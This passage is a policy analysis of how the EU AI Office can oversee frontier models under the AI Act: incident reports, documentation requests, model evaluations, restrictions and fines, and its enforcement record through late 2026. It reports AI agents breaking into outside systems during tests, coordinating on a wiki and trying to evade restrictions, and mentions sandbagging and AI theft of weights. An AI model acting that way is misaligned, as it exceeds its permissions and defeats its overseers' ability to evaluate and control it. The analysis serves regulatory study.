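Even if the law covers the test, the breach may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. No deaths were reported, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. To qualify, the breach would have to count as serious harm to property or as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, perhaps on data protection. The case is clearer under the Code, because this was a cyberattack by a signatory's models.

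### What Anthropic reported, and what OpenAI left out

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx. On 31 July, a Commission official said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

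No published source seems to show whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report. The official said the companies would send more information and the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". This fits either a formal report from Anthropic or a phone call. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the five days began when Anthropic learned that its models were involved, which may have been long after the tests.

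In September, two more cases involving OpenAI became public. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which had tried to get around their restrictions, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Other researchers said that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

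Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on either case. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this for RubyGems. Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which both ABC Color and Hennis took to be about the wiki. But he does not name the incident in the words they quote, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

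Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading is legally defensible. Hennis finds it hard to fit the wiki case into the definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. But the case was a warning that OpenAI's agents could act together on outside websites without permission. If OpenAI had noticed this in June and been obliged to report it, the AI Office could have asked, before the agents reached Hugging Face, how well the company isolated them.

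GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends mandatory reports on near misses and on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office therefore depends largely on the company's own account of what caused an incident.

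The main difficulty with reporting near misses is volume. Agents under test may try forbidden things many times a day, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit could not read a report on each attempt. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that required a report only when an agent had reached a system outside the company. That rule would have covered both the wiki and RubyGems cases, since OpenAI does not dispute that its agents used the RubyGems registry. It might need an exception for ordinary web browsing.

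### The documents that providers keep ready

Annex XI of the Act lists the contents of the technical documentation that most providers must keep. The first section covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training process, data, compute and energy consumption. The second section applies only to models with systemic risk and adds the evaluations and their results, adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together.

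The Code's Transparency chapter offers a Model Documentation Form for the first section. The form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build products on the model. Those companies can routinely get the items meant for them. The provider keeps the items for the AI Office until the Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's tasks. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has not promised to use the form, but it must still keep the documentation that Annex XI requires.

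Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers the documents supplied on request. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods. The AI Office could use this information to answer questions that a Model Report leaves open, such as why the testers stopped when they did.

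The AI Office holds none of these documents until it asks for them. This protects trade secrets, because someone who broke into the Office's files would not find the architecture of every frontier model. It also gives staff much less to read. The Commission can back its requests with legal powers, but someone at the Office must first suspect a problem and know enough about the model to ask the right question.

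Signatories may also keep the records of their decisions in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. This saves work, since the Office may never ask. But a company might compile the record after an incident, when it has a strong incentive to make its decisions look careful. Original emails and meeting notes would be more convincing than a summary written for the regulator.

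Signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years after they place the model on the market. The company in the invented example released its model on 3 May 2027, so it must keep the documentation until at least May 2037. Signatories must also keep earlier versions of the Model Documentation, so the AI Office could compare what the company wrote before and after an incident. The company could delete its records of an August 2027 incident after August 2032, almost five years before it could delete the technical documents.

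The rules fit unreleased models less well. Signatories must have the Model Documentation ready when they place a model on the market, and the ten-year retention period also starts then. If a company shelves a model from a new pre-training run, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, it is unclear how much the company must document or how long it must keep the records.

### What these channels add to a Model Report

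Suppose that in August 2027, a criminal group uses the invented model to break into a hospital network. The company had called such an attack "unlikely" in its Model Report. The AI Office could now learn different things from each source:

| Question | Model Report at release | Incident report | Documents on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a hospital? | It solved 14 of 40 test challenges | It helped to do so, through a known chain of events | Details of how the company ran and scored its tests |
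| Do the filters work? | The company describes them and their known limits | How the attackers got past them | More detail on the filters' design |
| Was the decision to release careful? | The justification that the company gave | Little, unless the root cause lies in that decision | Records of the main decisions, and of why the company chose its test methods |

The incident report is the only one of the three that has to describe what happened outside the company's tests. If the attackers had needed 200 attempts to get past the filters, the AI Office could ask why the company's monitoring had not stopped them after 20. The answer would come too late to help the hospital, but it could affect whether the company keeps selling the model in its current form and whether it can use the same filters for its next model.

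Documents supplied on request can arrive earlier, because the AI Office chooses when to ask. In the invented timetable, with a release on 3 May, the Office could ask in April for the evaluation results the company already had. These would be incomplete, since the company would still be testing, but a bad result could lead the company to delay the release or strengthen its filters.

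## What the AI Office can do with the information

In the invented entry for cyber risk, a model solved 14 of 40 hacking challenges with one attempt at each, just short of the company's limit of 40%. Suppose a reader at the AI Office suspects that the model would pass the limit if it had more attempts. The Office could pursue this suspicion in five ways, which range from an informal question to a fine:

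| Step | Condition | The company's rights | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | It can decline to take part | No fine, but a formal request may follow |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Act requires the documents, or the Commission needs the information to assess compliance | To know the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Fine |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The company's answers are insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | To know the reasons and the exact access required, and to object to the experts | Fine |
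| Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; new safeguards also require an evaluation that raised serious concern | To comment first, except in urgent cases, and to offer commitments | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | To see the preliminary findings and the file, to reply, and to go to court | The Commission has five years to enforce payment |

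These powers apply whether or not the company has signed the Code. The European Parliament and Council left all four articles unchanged in the Digital Omnibus.

### Informal questions

In a technical compliance dialogue, the AI Office could ask why the testers allowed only one attempt and whether the company also has results for ten. If it does and they look harmless, a single call could settle the matter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that these dialogues will continue, and may intensify, now that the Office has formal powers to use when a dialogue fails.

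A company may decline to answer in such a dialogue, but it is less clear whether the Commission could fine it for a misleading answer. Article 101 allows fines for companies that ignore a request under Article 91 or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The second part most naturally refers to replies to such a request, although a lawyer could argue that it also covers informal answers.

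The Act also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information or access to a model, or asking the company to take a measure. This step is more formal because an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period in which the Commission can fine the company.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, but must give good reasons. The Commission first used this power in August 2026.

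Article 91(5) requires the provider to "supply the information requested", according to the copy published by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

Some of the confusion about this comes from the Omnibus, which introduced a "simple request" that companies do not have to answer. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* traces the idea to negotiations between the member states, who wanted to let companies decline to respond but still fine them for distorted data. The final text does this, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The law firm article on Mondaq makes the same distinction.

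| Type of request | Must the company answer? | Must the answer be correct? | Must it be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system (Article 75a) | No | Yes | Only as far as needed to avoid misleading the Office |
| Request by decision about an AI system (Article 75a) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request about a general-purpose model (Article 91) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company could ignore a simple request from the AI Office for information on whether its chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine, but it would have to answer a request under Article 91 for information on how well the underlying model can break into hospital networks. Both kinds of request must state their legal basis, so the company can tell which one it has received.

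In other ways, the AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models. When it investigates a system, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Act gives it no such powers over models, so there it has to rely on written answers and its own tests. The European Parliament and Council allow the Office to use what it learns about a system for any purpose under the Act, so an inspection of a chatbot could turn up useful documents about the model behind it. But the Office would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot.

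The company may also have no results to provide when the Commission requests them. If it never gave its model a second attempt, it can truthfully say so, and Article 91 does not clearly allow the Commission to order new tests. The AI Office would then have to test the model itself.

### Access to the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It does not have to request information before an evaluation for systemic risks, which could save several weeks.

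*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. An implementing regulation contains practical rules for applying an existing law. This one entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers began.

The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for several kinds of access:

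- an application programming interface (API), through which software sends questions to the model and receives its answers;
- the source code and the model weights, which are the model's learned parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is working;
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees.

Access can go beyond the last item, because under the regulation it "may include but is not limited to" what employees have. It must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the company must ensure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the work. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a company could not comply by offering a connection limited to ten questions an hour.

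The evaluators could check the invented entry through an API by giving the model ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges, or 400 runs. But the company's filters might block many of the requests, and the result would then reflect the filters more than the model. If employees have a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, the evaluators could use that one. With the weights, they could train the model further on hacking tasks, as a well-resourced thief might.

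The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) welcomes this list because testing through an API alone can miss systemic risks. It cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR described that evaluation as "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that it might not have detected a model that deliberately performed badly. Access to a model's internals gives evaluators more ways to look for sandbagging, though it doesn't guarantee that they will notice it.

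The software industry association BSA objected that the list goes well beyond the wording of Article 92, and asked the Commission to remove source code. That request was unlikely to achieve much, since Article 92 itself mentions source code. It is more debatable whether weights and hosting infrastructure count as the "further appropriate technical means and tools" mentioned in Article 92. Weights probably do, because evaluators need them for some tests. BSA's objection is stronger for infrastructure owned by a third-party cloud company, since a developer that rents its servers may not be able to let anyone inspect them.

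### Logging and outside experts

The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn which questions the evaluators ask and train the model to do well on them without making it safer in general.

However, companies also use logs to detect intruders. If evaluators use a version without safeguards and the company cannot see who is using it, a thief could exploit this. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked the Commission to do more to protect the integrity and security of models. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only "to the extent necessary" for the evaluation. This should let a company keep its general security monitoring, as long as that monitoring doesn't reveal the tests.

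The AI Office's small evaluation unit could not run many such tests alone, so the Commission may appoint independent experts. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select others through a public call or from a standing list, or hire them under the EU's financial rules. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

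None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. The company being evaluated can object to the choice, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard makes it harder for a company to delay an evaluation by disputing every appointment.

### Safeguards, restriction and recall

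Suppose the evaluators find that the model solves 60% of the challenges when it has ten attempts. Under Article 93, the Commission could then ask the company to verify the identity of users who want advanced hacking help, for example, or to stop offering the model in the EU until it has better filters.

A company that does not comply with one of these "requests", as the Act calls them, risks a fine. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It is slightly odd that Article 93 does not repeat this condition for the more drastic steps of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A court would presumably still expect strong evidence for a recall, but the text seems to allow the Commission to restrict a model without evaluating it first.

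Article 94 gives the company the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks, including at least ten working days to comment before the Commission takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, which may be the quickest outcome for both sides. In the example, the company could promise to introduce identity checks within two weeks and avoid a long argument about whether its original limit was reasonable.

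The European Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed if the company breaks a binding commitment, if the Commission relied on incorrect information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The Commission has no technical means to switch off a model. If a company refuses to withdraw its model, the model stays available while the Commission pursues a fine.

### How large a fine can be

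The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% amount is higher when turnover is above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
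| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

A young company with little revenue could therefore face a fine worth most of its turnover. The rules on AI systems protect smaller firms by applying the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this protection to small mid-caps. Article 101 has no such rule for models. The Commission must still keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so it would probably fine a small company far less than the maximum for a first mistake.

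For a large company, the maximum fine is about 11 days of turnover. A firm with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could earn back a €600 million fine fairly quickly if an early release brought in many new customers, and it might then find the fine tolerable. But it would also have to consider the risk of a recall, further fines for continued breaches, and customers who do not want to build on a model in dispute with the regulator.

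Uuk criticised the lack of a clear basis for periodic penalty payments, which a company pays for each day that it fails to comply. The European Parliament and Council created such payments for AI systems. The most natural reading of the rather unclear wording limits them to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the firm with €20 billion in annual turnover. The final implementing regulation mentions periodic payments in its rules on time limits, but neither it nor Article 101 sets their maximum size or the conditions under which the Commission can impose them on a model provider.

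These daily payments would take 219 days to add up to €600 million, so a single fine can be a much larger penalty. But a company pays the fine after a long procedure, whereas daily payments give it a reason to comply right away. That difference could matter for a model already on the market.

### The right to reply and the time limits

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and it can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page, not counting annexes that only contain evidence.

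Once it has the preliminary findings, the company can also see the documents cited in them. As a rule, its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not share its contents with the company. For example, if the Commission used test results from a competitor's Model Report to argue that the invented company should have allowed ten attempts, the outside experts could check the comparison without revealing the competitor's methods to their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers and experts.

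If the Commission fines a company, the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period begins when it stops. Any investigative step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five years, but the Commission must normally act within ten years. If the invented company gives a misleading answer on 7 June 2027, the Commission could fine it until June 2032. If the Commission sends another request in March 2030, it has until March 2035, and further steps could extend this to June 2037 at the latest. Time spent in court extends the deadline further.

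A signatory may delete its incident records after five years, so they could be gone while the Commission could still impose a fine. Requesting the records early would avoid this problem.

### What changed from the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describe the draft, which was similar to the final text in most respects. The main differences concern the details:

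| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logging | The company may have to "disable and remove" it | The company may have to disable it |
| Experts' contracts with providers | The Commission considers the previous 12 months | It considers at least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
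| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision; the words "at any time" are gone |

Companies benefited most from the extra week, and CCIA Europe's general call for stronger rights of defence may have helped bring it about. They had less success in limiting access. According to PPC Land, the Dutch business association AI & Partners complained that employee-level access would vary between companies and that companies could not contest the terms before complying. The final text keeps employee-level access and adds no special procedure for challenging it. A company could presumably still challenge the decision in the EU courts, but it would have to provide access in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision.

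Uuk made seven requests, and the Commission met them only in part:

| What the Future of Life Institute wanted | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' independence | Declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts, but no ban on joining an AI company afterwards |
| Interim measures for models already on the market, and after proceedings open | No express confirmation of the first; interim measures remain limited to the time before proceedings |
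| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | General protection of confidential information, with no specific rule on identity |
| Clear rules on periodic penalty payments | None |
| Published findings and a formal role for civil society | Neither |
| Longer evaluations for riskier models | No rule on duration |
| Access to models both with and without safeguards | No express rule, but employee-level access could cover both |

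Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the last three years, but that few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them work for the companies that develop them. He therefore proposed having no restrictions based on experts' past jobs until August 2028, and then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. He also proposed barring experts from working for a model provider for 12 months after their appointment. The final text leaves more to the Commission's judgement, which makes it easier to find experts but harder for outsiders to trust their independence.

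The limit on interim measures may have little effect on models that are already on sale. The regulation lists "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available" as an example of an interim measure. In EU product law, a company makes a product available every time it supplies it, not just the first time, so the example should cover models already on sale. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can no longer order interim measures under this regulation, but it can still request a restriction under Article 93.

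### Whether the Commission could stop a release in time

The AI Office cannot license a release in advance. In the invented timetable, it receives the Model Report on release day, 3 May 2027. Even if the Office worked quickly, the ordinary steps could take until August:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The company releases the model and delivers the report |
| 14 May | The Office has read the report and asks informal questions |
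| 24 May | The answers are unsatisfactory, so the Commission sends a formal request with a two-week deadline |
| 7 June | The company replies that it has no results for repeated attempts |
| 21 June | The Commission requests access to the model within a week |
| 28 June | The evaluators start 20 business days of testing |
| 26 July | The Commission tells the company that it intends to restrict the model |
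| 9 August | The company's ten working days to comment end |

By then, the model would have been on sale for 14 weeks. The timetable leaves out public holidays and assumes that the company meets every deadline. If the AI Office went directly from its informal questions to an evaluation, it could save perhaps four weeks.

In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, under Article 5(3) of the regulation. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

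The second condition is hard to meet because a model can be dangerous without its provider having broken the law. The company in the invented entry did test its model and justify its decision. The AI Office may think one attempt per challenge was too few, but it would need technical arguments, and probably the missing results, to show that the company breached its duty to evaluate the model properly. It could hardly get these and adopt a formal decision on the same day.

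The case would be easier if the report showed that the company had not tested the model for cyber risk at all. A reader could notice this in an hour, and Article 55 clearly requires providers to evaluate their models. The Commission would still have to draft the order, get it checked by its lawyers and formally adopt it, but this might take days instead of months. If the company offered the model only through its own servers, an order on 7 May could still prevent most of the harm.

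A company might also challenge the Commission's power to issue the order. The EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets themselves provide for interim measures, but the AI Act does not mention them for models. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation. Such a regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add an essential new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only describes how to do this urgently. Both arguments are plausible, and the first company to receive an order would have good reason to test them in court.

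Interim measures are more useful if the AI Office does not wait for the Model Report. The Commission thinks the duty to assess systemic risk applies during development, and the example of preventing a model from being made available suggests that it can act before a release. Suppose the Commission requested the existing test results on 5 April, with a two-week deadline. It would have the answer on 19 April, two weeks before the release on 3 May. If the answer showed that the company had not tested for cyber risk and did not intend to, the Commission would have time to order the company not to release the model.

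This depends on the AI Office knowing which model to ask about. The notification and the Framework can help, but no rule requires the company to tell the Office the release date in advance, so the Office would have to ask for that too.

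## How the AI Office has used the information so far

The AI Office can receive a report, ask the company about it, persuade the company to change a practice, or hand the matter to the Commission for a formal decision. The public record from August 2025 to early December 2026 contains many examples of the Office receiving reports and asking companies about them, but no confirmed example of a changed practice and no formal decision about a model.

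| Date | What happened | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to July 2026 | Companies send information, and the AI Office holds technical compliance dialogues | Information received, questions asked |
| May 2026 | OpenAI offers access to a model, and Anthropic meets the Commission | Access offered, with no known result |
| July 2026 | The AI Office tells signatories to limit their use of "marginal-risk" clauses | Possibly a practice changed |
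| July to September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission on their agents' breaches | Information received |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests | Questions asked |
| 28 October 2026 | The Commission publishes a report on risk responsibilities | General guidance |
| 6 November 2026 | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents | Questions asked |
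| By 9 November 2026 | Companies have answered the August safety questions | Information received |
| 27 November 2026 | The AI Office announces a workshop on embedded evaluators | Preparation of possible guidance |

### The first year of dialogues

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the year before enforcement began in one sentence, which states that the AI Office "received information and held technical compliance dialogues" to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission does not seem to have published how many dialogues took place, which companies took part or any improvement that resulted. It could describe an improvement without revealing secrets, for example by stating that two companies now repeat their cyber tests with the safeguards switched off.

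In July 2026, the AI Office told companies to use marginal-risk clauses, which refer to a rival's release, only in exceptional circumstances. The Office was responding to clauses that companies had put in their Frameworks, and its instruction is the closest thing to a visible result so far. No company is publicly known to have rewritten or dropped its clause since then.

The dialogues also seem to have affected which companies later received formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in August that some providers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that answered informal questions well may therefore have avoided a formal request.

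### Talks about access to models

In spring 2026, the Commission also discussed getting access to the models themselves. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access (Landauro, 2026, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*). The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to the company's models, which included Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that spring.

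It was still unclear who would use the access OpenAI was offering. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Regnier said the candidates were the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office, and the Commission department to which the Office belongs. ENISA might look for weaknesses in European networks before attackers found them, whereas the AI Office would need to check whether the company had assessed the model's risks properly. ENISA could use the model to repair a hospital's software, for example, without anyone learning whether the company's own tests were any good.

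The Commission had no enforcement powers, so it depended on the companies' goodwill. A company that offers access voluntarily can also decide which version of the model to show and for how long.

Access became a diplomatic problem in June, when Anthropic cut off access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026). In July, the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and still relied on negotiated access to American models. There seems to be no public information on whether the AI Office has tested a model from either company.

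### New powers and the summer's breaches

Just before the enforcement powers began, the Commission announced three new ways for people outside its dialogues to send the AI Office information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes them:

- a complaint tool, which anyone can use to report providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises;
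- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models;
- a channel for companies that build products on a general-purpose model and think its provider has broken the rules.

The whistleblower tool could be especially useful, because almost everything else the AI Office receives about a model comes from the company that made it. For example, an employee could tell the Office that managers had cut a test short, even if the company had left this out of its Model Report. The Commission does not seem to have published how many people have used any of these tools.

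The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. His work includes model testing and evaluation.

Civil-society organisations wanted the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She thought the Commission should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. A Commission official told Soares the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

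By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Accounts differ on how the Commission first heard about this. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to a Reuters report in Bangladesh's Financial Express.

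The officials were in a better position to know, although they had an interest in appearing well informed. Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not pass on what OpenAI had told it. The advance notice was probably short. OpenAI went public a day after it identified its agents as the likely cause, so it is unlikely to have given the Commission more than a day's notice unless it had suspected its agents earlier.

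In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* links this report to the agents' use of a German wiki, but other reporting disputes that link. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier said, adding that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. The Next Web infers that the Commission is reading the reports' contents. That may well be right, but a spokesman could say the same about a report nobody had read. Regnier announced no further steps, saying only that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI.

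### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Virkkunen said in an interview on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

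Several accounts also run two different sets of questions together. For example, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Virkkunen distinguished between the sets in her interview with Euractiv:

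| | Safety and security | Training data and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the questions | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 AI companies |
| What the Commission asked about | Protection against theft, outside evaluators, and monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules, and the public summary of training data |
| How it chose the companies | It left out some with which it already had a close dialogue | They had not published the summary, or had not answered informal questions |

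The drafters of the Code expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk obligations, so it is unlikely that more than 30 received the full set of safety questions. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" about their duties under Article 55. Some companies may therefore have received both sets, perhaps in a single letter. The total number of recipients depends on how many companies received both, which the Commission has not explained.

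In its safety questions, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and the buildings and computers that house them, so that neither "humans nor AI" could steal a model, as Virkkunen put it. (An AI system could do this by copying a model's parameters to a computer outside the company's control.) The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use once it is public.

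The second set was less about dangerous capabilities. Euractiv had previously found that many companies had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all. For these companies, the informal approach had failed. Anyone could see that a summary was missing, so the AI Office could notice this without a confidential report.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but companies had to answer them, unlike the Omnibus's simple requests about AI systems. Euractiv expects the Commission to send a second request to any company that does not answer the first, and to consider a fine only after that.

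The Commission did not name any recipients at first. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. In October, the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* also names Google and reports that the requests went to "all" large developers. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's statement in August that the Commission had left some providers out. She may have meant smaller providers, or the newspaper may have generalised.

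On 9 November, Virkkunen said the companies had replied to the safety questions and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This was 11 weeks after the Office sent the requests. The hypothetical enforcement timetable gave a company two weeks to answer and the Commission two more to request access to the model. The first case has moved much more slowly, though the Office had several companies' answers to read.

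### Virkkunen's remarks in October

In early October, Virkkunen commented on AI companies' warnings that their own technology could be extremely dangerous. She said the warnings might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She thought the main current risks were in cybersecurity, and warned that terrorists might later use more capable models, or that such models could help people develop biological weapons, according to cash.ch.

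The choice is less simple than this makes it sound, because a company could reply that its model is dangerous without safeguards but safe enough with them. Signatories have to compare the two cases in a Model Report, so the AI Office should have material for judging this reply, but Virkkunen did not cite any.

At a conference in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen went further, saying that companies "are not investing enough time and resources" in testing their models, according to Kleine Zeitung. If this came from the reports or the August replies, it would be the first public finding based on them. Companies must describe in each Model Report how much time testers had, so the Office could check whether they usually allowed the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate. But she gave no figures and also blamed competition between companies, so she may have been giving a general impression.

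On 9 October, she had called a meeting of the scientific panel about the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in her speech she mentioned cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. It also reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. That advice cannot have come from the October meeting, because the requests had gone out in August, but the panel had also met in the summer and may have given it then.

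The Commission does not seem to have opened formal proceedings, although several news reports, including *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), described its contact with the two companies as an investigation. In November, Virkkunen told ECO that the first steps are always requests for information and that it was "also possible" to start investigations. The subjects that Punto Informatico lists for the supposed new investigation also match those of the August requests. "Investigation" is still a fair description in the everyday sense, since the Commission was trying to find out whether the companies had followed the law.

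According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said of the Hugging Face case that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. The statement suggests how the Commission might argue a case, but it is not a decision against OpenAI.

### The questions of November 2026

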